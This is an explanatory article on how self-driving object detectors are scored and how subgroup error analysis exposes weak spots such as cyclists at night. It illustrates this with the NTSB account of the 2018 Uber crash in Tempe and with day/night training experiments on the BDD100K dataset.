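# Night and Cyclist Detection Failures in Self-Driving Perception, and How Subgroup Error Analysis Finds Them

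## How a detector is scored and what an average hides

Self-driving cars and cars with automatic braking use perception software to track what is on the road around them. The software uses data from cameras, radar and, in many vehicles, lidar, a sensor that measures distance with its own laser light and so does not depend on street lighting. Most perception systems are built around an object detector, a model that marks each object in an image or sensor scan with a box, a class such as "car" or "cyclist", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers train a detector on images with correct boxes drawn by hand, then test it on other images labelled the same way.

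Developers and researchers usually summarize a detector's performance as one number, averaged over the whole test set. Night scenes and cyclists tend to count for little in that average because driving data contain relatively few of them, although they matter a great deal on the road. Cameras also get less light and contrast in the dark. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested several well-known detectors on mostly simulated footage of a stop sign and found that dim conditions, such as fog or a low sun, degraded detection more than any other factor it varied. A cyclist in dark clothing is harder to detect than a stop sign. Evaluators usually find such weaknesses through subgroup error analysis, in which they split the test set by a stated property and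 score each part separately. The scores and their margins of error need some care.

### From boxes to a score

An evaluator first has to match predicted boxes to labelled objects. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a labelled cyclist fills a box 40 pixels wide and 80 high. A predicted box of the same size, placed 10 pixels too far to the right, shares 2,400 square pixels with the label, and the two boxes together cover 4,000, so the IoU is 0.6. At 20 pixels too far, it drops to 0.33. The same error in pixels lowers the IoU more when the boxes are smaller. For a distant cyclist only 10 pixels wide, an error of 5 pixels is enough to bring it down to 0.33.

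*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes the matching procedure that most benchmarks follow in some form. A prediction matches a label if it has the right class and its overlap with the label, measured as IoU, exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. Each label can match at most one prediction, and if several qualify, *TIDE* chooses the one with the largest overlap. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji et al., 2026), a study of blood smears, instead matches predictions in order of confidence, following the rule of PASCAL VOC, an older image benchmark. For an isolated object, the choice of rule affects only which box counts as the match.

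Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses, so a recall of 85% means a miss rate of 15%. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real. Recall and precision both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a prediction. The table below shows an invented case with four labelled cyclists, A to D, and six predictions in order of confidence. The last two columns give precision and recall with the threshold set just below each row's confidence score.

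| Confidence | Overlap with a label | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | IoU 0.81 with A | match | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.80 | none (a signpost) | false alarm | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.71 | IoU 0.60 with B | match | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.55 | IoU 0.66 with A, already matched | duplicate | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.35 | IoU 0.33 with C | misplaced | 2/5 | 2/4 |
| 0.30 | IoU 0.70 with D | match | 3/6 | 3/4 |

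With a threshold of 0.5, the system keeps four predictions and finds two cyclists. The detector put a well-placed box around D, but D counts as a miss because the box's confidence was only 0.30. A threshold of 0.25 would recover D, but no threshold would recover C.

Average precision (AP) removes the dependence on a single confidence threshold. The evaluator plots precision against recall down the whole list, smooths the curve so that precision never rises as recall grows, and takes the area under it. Here precision is 1 over the first quarter of recall, 2/3 over the second, 1/2 over the third and zero over the last, which gives an AP of 0.54. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Bolya and colleagues note that since the COCO benchmark it has also been common to average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The choice of IoU threshold can change the score considerably,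 since at 0.75 only the first row of the table still counts as a match, and AP for the same predictions falls to 0.25.

AP is also poorly suited to driving because it covers all confidence thresholds, while the software in a car often acts on one. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a car following another on a highway. At close range, the detector's confidence in the leading car stayed at 0.90 or above. Beyond about 70 metres, it fluctuated, with brief drops as low as 0.24, although the car remained in plain view. A control system with a fixed threshold of 0.4 would have repeatedly lost and regained the leading car. AP reveals little of this instability because it treats each frame as a separate picture.

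### Slices of the test set

A slice, or subgroup, is a subset of the test data that shares a stated property, such as night frames. A joint slice shares two or more properties, such as cyclists at night. The slice gap is the difference between a detector's score on a slice and its score on a stated comparison set.

mAP already guards against one sort of neglect. Because it averages over classes, each class carries equal weight, and in a benchmark with ten classes the cyclist class makes up a tenth of the score whether the test set contains 500 cyclists or 50,000. Lighting gets no such treatment. To compute the AP for cyclists, the evaluator pools the predictions from every image, day and night, into one ranked list, and each condition then counts in proportion to how many cyclists it contains. A rare class still counts. A rare condition nearly vanishes.

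The following numbers are invented, and use recall because it is easy to add up.

| Slice | Labelled objects | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cyclists by day | 14,500 | 13,340 | 92% |
| Non-cyclists at night | 5,000 | 4,250 | 85% |
| Cyclists by day | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| Cyclists at night | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All objects | 20,000 | 17,940 | 89.7% |

A detector can have an overall recall of 89.7% and still miss half of all cyclists at night. If a later version missed every cyclist at night, overall recall would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point, to 89.45%, and most readers of a results table would overlook the change.

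Splitting by class helps. Recall for all cyclists drops from 70% to 60%, and the average of cyclist and non-cyclist recall, weighted equally as in mAP, drops from 80.1% to 75.1%. Splitting by lighting hardly helps. Recall at night drops only from 84.3% to 83.3%, because 98% of the objects in the night slice are not cyclists. An evaluator who reported a night score and a cyclist score would see one small drop and one moderate drop, and neither would show that the detector misses every cyclist at night.

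The evaluator also cannot work out recall for the joint slice, cyclists at night, from the separate night and cyclist slices. In the original table, recall for non-cyclists is 7 points lower at night than by day, and daytime recall is 17 points lower for cyclists than for everything else. If these two differences added up, recall for cyclists at night would be 68%. It is 50%, because in this example darkness lowers recall much more for cyclists than for other objects. The size of the gap also depends on the comparison set. Recall for cyclists at night is 25 points below that for cyclists by day, 35 below that for non-cyclists at night, and almost 40 below the overall score. The comparison with cyclists by day comes closest to measuring the effect of darkness on cyclists, but part of that gap may be due to a confounder, a property such as distance that differs between the slices and may itself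 cause the gap.

Precision is harder to split by subgroup than recall. Recall can be computed on any slice of the labels, because every labelled object has properties. A false alarm matches no real object, so it has no age or clothing. An evaluator can assign it to the night slice, since lighting belongs to the whole frame, but not to a slice of child cyclists. Precision also depends on how common the objects are. Suppose a detector finds 80% of cyclists and produces ten false ones per thousand frames, day or night. If a thousand day frames contain 100 cyclists and a thousand night frames contain 20, its precision is 89% by day and 62% at night. AP is calculated from precision, so part of a day–night gap in AP can come from the number of cyclists in the frames rather than from any change in how well the detector works.

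The same problem occurs outside driving. In *Model validation in machine learning*, whose examples come from medicine, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) recommend reporting results by patient or by hospital because a strong pooled score can conceal a subgroup on which the model does badly. In driving, the number of possible subgroups is very large, so some researchers have turned to software that automatically searches for those on which a model fails.

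### How much a hundred boxes can show

The recall of 50% for cyclists at night rests on 100 boxes. If those boxes are independent of one another, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from about 40% to 60%. For a recall p measured on n objects, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The more familiar textbook interval, which assumes that errors follow a normal curve, is unreliable on small slices. If the detector finds every object, or none, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the detection rate is known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several intervals on simulated data with known success rates. At 100 observations, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.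 It addresses tests of language models, but the same arithmetic applies to counts of detected and missed objects.

Independence is the larger worry. Driving datasets often consist of video clips, and ten boxes from one clip may well show the same cyclist, in the same jacket, under the same street lamp. If the detector misses that cyclist in one frame it will probably miss the cyclist in the next. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for how much evidence is left once this is taken into account:

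effective sample size ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of observations, m the average number per cluster, and ρ the correlation within a cluster. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, with a correlation of 0.6, are worth about 48 independent observations.

Now suppose the 100 cyclists at night come from 10 clips with 10 boxes each, and that the correlation within a clip is 0.5. The effective sample size is then 100/5.5, or about 18, and the Wilson interval widens to roughly 29% to 71%. Labelling more frames of the same clips would barely help. With 100 boxes per clip, the slice would contain 1,000 boxes, but the effective sample size would rise only to about 20. Matching 100 independent boxes would take 55 clips of 10 boxes each. The number of boxes is therefore a poor measure of coverage, meaning how much independent test evidence a slice contains.

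Correlation within clips makes the gap between day and night less certain too. If the 400 daytime cyclists also come in clips of ten with the same correlation, the 95% interval for the 25-point gap runs from close to zero to nearly 50 points. If the boxes were independent, there would be no doubt that the gap was real.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, since the exact value is unknown in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) estimates the dependence from the data and corrects the standard error on a "sliding scale". If all results in a cluster agree perfectly, the cluster counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, the correction disappears. Another method is to resample whole videos at random many times and measure how much the score varies. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of models that predict what happens next in a video, did this with 27,000 trials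 from 704 videos, and its intervals became up to 2.12 times as wide as when each trial counted separately. The factor in the invented example is about 2.2, so the assumption is not unreasonable, although how strongly results cluster will differ between tasks.

Neither method gives a reliable interval for a slice with ten clips. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered correction also produces intervals with the wrong coverage when data are scarce, and that resampling the data, at least for independent observations, does poorly in small samples. The range of 29% to 71% is best read as a rough indication of how large the uncertainty is, because its endpoints are also uncertain.

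Slices with no observed misses should be read with the same caution. If a detector finds all n objects in a slice, the upper end of the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and it approximates the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the miss rate that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no misses. A perfect score on 100 independent cyclists is compatible with a miss rate of 3%, and an evaluator needs 300 without a miss to lower the limit to 1%. If the 100 boxes carry only as much information as 18 independent ones, the limit is around 15%. Drug safety researchers use the rule in the same way, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies it to subgroups by age and gender.

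*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, also recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a report lists zero events. The same question applies to the labels used to score a detector. If a human labeller overlooked a cyclist in a dark frame, that cyclist has no box, so missing them doesn't lower the detector's recall, and a confidence interval doesn't correct for the missing label.

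### Missed, misnamed, misplaced and late

Recall counts all failures to match the same way, so it doesn't show an engineer what went wrong. Bolya and colleagues built the TIDE toolkit to identify the causes. It sorts errors into six types, using IoU thresholds of 0.5 for good overlap and 0.1 for essentially none.

- A classification error is a well-placed box with the wrong class, such as a cyclist marked as a pedestrian.
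- A localisation error is a box with the right class but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5.
- A box can have both faults at once: the wrong class and a poor overlap.
- A duplicate is an additional box on an object that another box has already matched.
- A background error is a box where there is no object at all, like the signpost in the table of six predictions.
- A missed object is a labelled object that the detector fails to find and that none of the classification or localisation errors explains.

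To measure how much each error type lowers AP, the toolkit repairs one type at a time and records how far AP rises. In the invented four-cyclist example, AP starts at 0.54. Moving the misplaced box onto cyclist C raises it to 0.75, removing the signpost raises it to 0.65, and removing the duplicate raises it to only 0.57. Each repair has to start from the original predictions. An earlier tool for the COCO benchmark kept each repair in place while making the next, and Bolya and colleagues showed that this inflates whichever type comes late in the order. When they swapped two of the steps, the apparent share of background errors became much smaller.

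These distinctions change how to read a slice. Of the 50 cyclists counted as missed by the invented detector at night, some may have a good box with the label "pedestrian", which is far better for emergency braking than no box. Others may have a box that sits half a bicycle to one side. But an error's type doesn't necessarily identify its cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that what TIDE counts as localisation errors mostly came from the component that assigns classes. A team that saw many misplaced boxes at night and tried to improve box placement could be working on the wrong part.

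A detector may also find an object correctly, but too late. *CaTDet* (2018) points out that the first detection of an object in a video matters more than later ones because it determines the response time. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, measured how poorly AP reflects this delay. When they deleted the first five detections of every object from an ordinary detector's output, mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. The average delay, which they define from the number of frames between an object's appearance and its first detection, rose from 9.0 to 13.8. They also compared a detector that does its full computation only on every tenth frame with one that examines every frame but had half the usual training. The first had a higher mAP, 0.613 against 0.567, but a slightly longer delay, 11.6 frames against 11.2. These detectors are old, but AP is still insensitive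 to delay because of how it is calculated.

If a detector with a recall of 50% had an independent, even chance of finding each cyclist in each frame, the expected delay would be one frame, which would be little cause for concern. Mao and colleagues found that real delays roughly follow this pattern, except that very long delays are much more common than it predicts, because some objects are hard to detect in frame after frame. A recall of 50% can therefore mean that the detector finds every cyclist in half of the frames, or that it finds half of the cyclists in every frame and never finds the others. High correlation within clips is a sign of the second case, so an evaluator should report the share of individual cyclists the detector never found as well as the share of boxes it missed.

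Detector scores alone cannot show whether a car would have stopped, because that also depends on the rest of the vehicle. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object and estimates its speed, a planner predicts where that object will go and chooses a path, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. In a driver-assistance system the driver remains responsible for braking, while in a driverless car the software has to do it. Vassilev and colleagues describe how errors affect these later stages: a missed object can lead to no reaction, a false one to needless braking, a misplaced one to a misjudged distance, and a tracking error to a wrong estimate of where somebody is heading. They calculate stopping distance as the distance covered during the reaction time plus the braking distance. At 48 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, that is about 26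 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. If a detector running at ten frames a second finds a cyclist five frames late, the car travels another 6.7 metres at that speed. But a tracker that is already following a cyclist can continue estimating the cyclist's position through a few missed frames, so the car does not always lose track of a person when the detector misses a box.

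## The 2018 Tempe crash: a person pushing a bicycle at night

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own driving system, which used lidar, radar and cameras. The system did all the driving on routes ATG had mapped. It was still in development, so an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

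The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. The report reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data that the driving system recorded.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class assigned | Predicted path | What happened |
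|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Lidar detects her as a new, unknown object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | New class, no tracking history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the SUV | Class unchanged, so the system uses her history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and left lane | Each change discards the history |
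| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | New class, no tracking history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Class unchanged |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path | System plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path | Steering plan no longer works; one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path | Delay ends; alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
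| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | 39 | – | – | Impact |

The SUV was travelling at about 72 km/h when its lidar first detected Herzberg and at 63 km/h when it hit her. It had begun to slow for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to her.

The driving system classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", which meant unknown. The class determined the object's likely goal. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. The system predicted an object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions. But it ignored those positions whenever the class changed, and it could not determine from a single position that Herzberg was walking across the road. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, so the system predicted that they would stay where they were and disregarded them unless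 they were directly in the SUV's path.

Lost history was only part of the problem. The class remained "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, yet the system kept predicting that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. That second of stable tracking was apparently not enough to override the assumption that bicycles follow lanes.

Even a correct classification might not have been enough. ATG's software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet (116 metres) away. Elsewhere, it could use a person's observed velocity to predict that they would cross, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. In this crash, its classification kept changing, and those changes kept erasing the track. ATG had reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to handle jaywalking pedestrians,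 and operators told investigators that they encountered them during tests.

The reason the classification kept changing is less clear. The combined outline of a person and a bicycle may have contributed, but the NTSB says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

### Detected, but not understood

Radar detected Herzberg when the SUV was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system tracked her until the impact. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) therefore describes the failure more precisely than the common summary that the car did not see her. When the NTSB released its preliminary findings in May 2018, with slightly different timings, Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University told the Arizona radio station KJZZ (2018) that the software should have predicted the collision path earlier.

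The common summary is more accurate for the cameras. In the recording from the driving system's forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors on its sides. A system relying on that camera alone would probably have had very little time to react. A person could see farther on the same road. Four days later, police repeated the scene at the same time of night. An officer driving the SUV at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres), though he presumably knew where to look.

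*NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives another version, in which the system could classify people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. One passage in the final report supports this version by attributing the system's failure to classify the person as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. In its later analysis, however, the NTSB explains that the system could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of jaywalking.

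The results below come from treating these 5.6 seconds of recorded data as a test case and assuming that each class lasted until the next recorded change. Recall here means the share of time, rather than of labelled boxes, in which the system's output counts as a match.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Recall, accepting any class | 100% |
| Recall, if the correct class is pedestrian | 0% |
| Recall, if the correct class is bicycle | 41% |
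| Changes of class | 5 at recorded times, plus several between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact |
| First prediction fully in the SUV's path | 1.2 seconds before impact, 4.4 seconds after detection |

A score based on detection alone would have counted Herzberg as detected throughout. The delay before first detection, which Mao and colleagues proposed as a measure for video, would also have looked good. Counting changes of class would have revealed the unstable tracking, but a system that classified her as a vehicle the whole time would have scored perfectly on that measure.

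The error of the predicted path is more informative. It is the distance between where the system expected an object to be at a given moment and where it actually was. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median kerb at first detection and, judging by the lane widths, about 40 feet from it at impact, so she was walking at roughly 1.6 metres per second. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the system predicted that she would stay still, so its prediction of her position at impact was wrong by about 4.2 metres. That is the width of a traffic lane, enough to place her beside the SUV rather than in front of it. Extending a straight line through her earlier positions would have given a better prediction.

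Path error also needs to be split by subgroup, because most vehicles follow their lanes and would keep the average low. The NTSB acknowledged that a standard measure of perception for automated vehicles would be difficult to develop.

### Pedestrian, cyclist or bicycle

The NTSB calls Herzberg a pedestrian because she was on foot. Datasets label riders and bicycles differently, so a test set may handle her in several ways. When each box can have only one class, the choice of class changes the score.

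If the label is "pedestrian", the woman does not appear in the cyclist slice. A well-placed box with the class "bicycle" then counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm for the bicycle class. If the label is "cyclist", the same prediction counts as correct, although it leads the system to predict that somebody is riding along the lane. If annotators draw separate boxes around the woman and the bicycle, a detector can get credit for finding the bicycle while missing the person pushing it.

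Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist matters little for emergency braking, but it can matter a great deal for predicting a path several seconds ahead. A test set can serve both uses if it records, separately from the class, whether a person has a bicycle, whether they are riding or walking, and whether they are moving along the road or across it. A person can then belong to several slices of the test set even if they have only one class. Herzberg could count among pedestrians at night, people with bicycles, and people crossing away from a crosswalk, and an evaluator could also examine the cases that fall into all three slices.

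Ordinary road testing can easily miss such a slice. ATG's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company allowed tests by day and night, but we cannot tell from the number of trips how often they met somebody pushing a bicycle across the road in the dark. ATG's crash records would not have helped much either. They listed 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in most of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle. The test vehicle struck something in only two, a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other, after the operator had taken control.

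### Braking, supervision and the company

The driving system also responded poorly once it had detected the danger. ATG had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. ATG accepted this delay in real emergencies to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres.

After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The limits were 7 metres per second squared for deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed for its rate of change. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the system detected the emergency. Even without the delay, the car could not have reached full braking before the impact,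 though braking earlier could still have reduced its speed. The NTSB concluded that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever ATG's system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

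The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the SUV was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the factory system was designed to respond to pedestrians. In a physical test, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, ran the same model at the crash speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. The NTSB therefore found that ATG had removed a layer of protection without replacing all its capabilities.

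However, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

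The NTSB attributed the crash to ATG's practices as well as the operator's lapse. People monitor automation poorly, especially when it rarely fails, and ATG had done little to compensate. Five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the footage, and it had neither a safety division nor a dedicated safety manager. The Board listed three contributing factors that resulted from ATG's inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle tests.

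ATG suspended road testing the day after the crash and resumed it in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each vehicle. It now left the Volvo braking system on. ATG's revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, says ATG reran the crash data through a later version of the software. According to ATG, that version correctly classified Herzberg at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was the company's own test on a case its engineers already knew, so it offers little evidence about how the software would handle other people pushing bicycles.

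Prosecutors did not bring criminal charges against Uber (Streetsblog, *Report Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash*, 2019). The company agreed in December 2020 to sell ATG to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, lost her job when ATG closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

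## Detectors trained by day and tested by night: the BDD100K experiments

The Tempe data cover one person on one road, so they cannot show how much worse detection usually is at night. Measuring that takes thousands of labelled images from both day and night. Many researchers have used BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving videos (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The detectors in these experiments are research models that process single camera images without lidar or radar, and no car brakes in response to their output.

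Tens of thousands of drivers uploaded the videos, each about 40 seconds long, from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Annotators drew boxes on the frame at the tenth second of each video, using ten classes. Each of these images also has tags for weather, scene type and time of day (daytime, night, or dawn/dusk). Every labelled image comes from a different video, so the same cyclist rarely appears in many of them. This makes the number of boxes a better guide to coverage than it is in datasets of consecutive frames.

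Lin, Parsi and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions*, counted 41,986 daytime images, 31,900 night images (40%) and 5,942 from dawn or dusk among 79,828 labelled images in BDD100K. Less than 2% of images in COCO, the general-purpose benchmark, show low light. This makes BDD100K unusually well suited to comparing day with night, although cyclists are rare in it.

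### The original experiment

Yu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, on three sets of 30,000 images: one of daytime images, one of images taken at night, dawn or dusk, and one a random mix. They then tested each detector on daytime and non-daytime images. Their AP is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so the scores look low compared with the later ones, most of which use a threshold of 0.5.

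| Training images | AP by day | AP outside daytime | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime only | 30.6 | 23.6 | 7.0 |
| Outside daytime only | 25.9 | 25.3 | 0.6 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 | 3.5 |

The daytime detector scored 7 points lower outside daylight. Part of that loss comes from domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Another part may come from the dark images, which contain less visible detail. The other two rows help separate these causes. Training on images taken outside daytime raised the non-daytime score by only 1.7 points, and training on the random mix raised it by 2.4. Changing the training images therefore recovered at most about a third of the loss. Darkness probably explains much of the remainder, but the objects in the two test slices may also differ in size or distance.

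The gap alone is a poor guide to which detector is best at night. Training on non-daytime images nearly closes it, but mainly because the daytime score drops by 4.7 points. The detector trained on the random mix has a larger gap but scores better in both conditions.

These detectors are old, but a recent experiment supports the same conclusion. *An Efficient and Lightweight Model for Traffic Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests YOLOv8n, a small, fast detector, trained on 2,450 night images from BDD100K. Its mAP was 38.6 on 21,992 other night images and 43.0 on 22,380 daytime images. If domain shift were the whole problem, a detector trained on night images should have done better on night images than on daytime ones.

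### How many night images, and which ones

Developers still have to decide how many night images to collect. Lin and colleagues built five training sets of about 32,000 images each, with different shares of day and night images, and kept the number of objects in each class as similar as they could. They then added between 2,383 and 4,278 dawn and dusk images to each set and trained again. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for YOLOv5s, the detector they used for their main results.

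| Day/night share (%) | Night images | Day score | Night score | Day score with dawn and dusk | Night score with dawn and dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 | 72.4 | 43.6 | 72.4 | 45.1 |
| 70/30 | 9,850 | 61.5 | 53.3 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| 50/50 | 16,416 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| 30/70 | 22,982 | 58.0 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 55.5 |
| 0/100 | 31,890 | 42.3 | 76.3 | 49.9 | 76.9 |

Moving from no night images to 9,850 raised the night score by almost 10 points. Beyond that, the scores did not consistently rise with the number of images. The even mix scored 10 points higher at night than the mix with 70% night images, and higher by day than the mix with 70% daytime images. Lin and colleagues conclude that selecting images carefully may help more than adding data. They recommend an even split for a detector that must work both day and night, and images from the matching time of day for one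 that works only by day or only at night.

The all-night detector's high score of 76.3 needs checking. Its training set contained 31,890 night images, and by the study's count there are only 31,900. Unless the night test images came from outside that count, nearly all of them were also training images, which would inflate the score. Overlap would also help explain why this detector did 34 points worse by day than at night, while the night-trained detectors in the other two experiments did slightly better by day. It would not explain the low night score of the 30/70 mix.

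The pattern also depends on the detector. With Faster R-CNN, the all-night set beat the even mix by 11.7 points at night, but with YOLOv7n, another small detector, the even mix was ahead by 0.3 points.

Xu (2025) got a more regular result with YOLOv5s in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. Every training set had 40,000 images, and the test used only night images from BDD100K's separate validation set. With no night images in training, the night mAP was 31.8. It rose to 41.9 with 5,000 night images, 43.4 with 10,000, 44.1 with 15,000 and 45.5 with 20,000. The first 5,000 accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain.

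Xu also used CycleGAN, a program that changes the style of a picture, to turn daytime images into artificial night ones. Adding these to the daytime-only training set raised the detector's night score from 31.8 to 37.9, which was still lower than the score with 5,000 real night images. When the real images were already evenly split between day and night, adding the artificial ones raised the score by only 0.2 points.

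Both studies held the total number of images fixed, so every extra night image replaced a daytime one. Neither compared different selections of the same number of night images. They support collecting at least several thousand night images, but do not show that choosing them carefully matters more than collecting more of them. The 2026 study offers a little direct evidence on selection. When the rare bicycle and motorcycle examples were repeated three times in the training set of a modified YOLOv8n, mAP on the large night test rose from 40.1 to 41.3 without any new images.

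Night scores fell by 0.2 and 1.4 points in two of the five mixes when dawn and dusk images were added, although Lin and colleagues report improvement across the board. The largest gain, 7.6 points, was in the daytime score of the all-night detector, which had previously trained on no daylight images, and some dawn and dusk images are fairly bright. Since the extra images also made the training sets larger, a fair test would add the same number of ordinary day or night images to another copy of each set.

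### Learning from night images without labels

Drawing boxes on night images is slow and difficult, while unlabelled night video is cheap. Day-to-night adaptation tries to use both labelled daytime images and unlabelled night ones. In the common teacher-student method, two copies of the same detector train together. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Teacher for Day-to-Night Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, use this procedure:

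1. The student trains on labelled daytime images, which the researchers have altered to look more like night.
2. The teacher, which starts as a copy of the student, predicts boxes on unlabelled night images. Predictions with high enough confidence become pseudo-labels.
3. The student trains on the night images as if a person had drawn those boxes.
4. The teacher's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, move slightly towards the student's: new teacher = 0.9996 × old teacher + 0.0004 × student.

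The last three steps repeat many thousands of times. The slow update makes the teacher an average of the student over roughly the last 2,500 steps, so one bad batch of images does little damage, but this averaging does not protect against recurring errors.

Kennerley, Wang and colleagues (2023), who developed an earlier method of this kind, *2PCNet*, explain how such errors grow. The teacher has learned from daylight images, so it is most confident about night objects that look much as they would by day. A high confidence threshold keeps these easy examples and discards the darker ones, so the student learns little from dark examples. Later, the teacher makes confident mistakes in dark areas, the student learns from them, and the next update passes them back to the teacher. Kennerley and colleagues found these errors mainly in dark or glaring parts of the image and among small objects.

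Missing boxes can also reinforce themselves. Detector training normally treats an area without a box as background. If the teacher misses a cyclist in a shadow, the student may learn to treat that kind of shape as background, which makes both models more likely to miss the next one.

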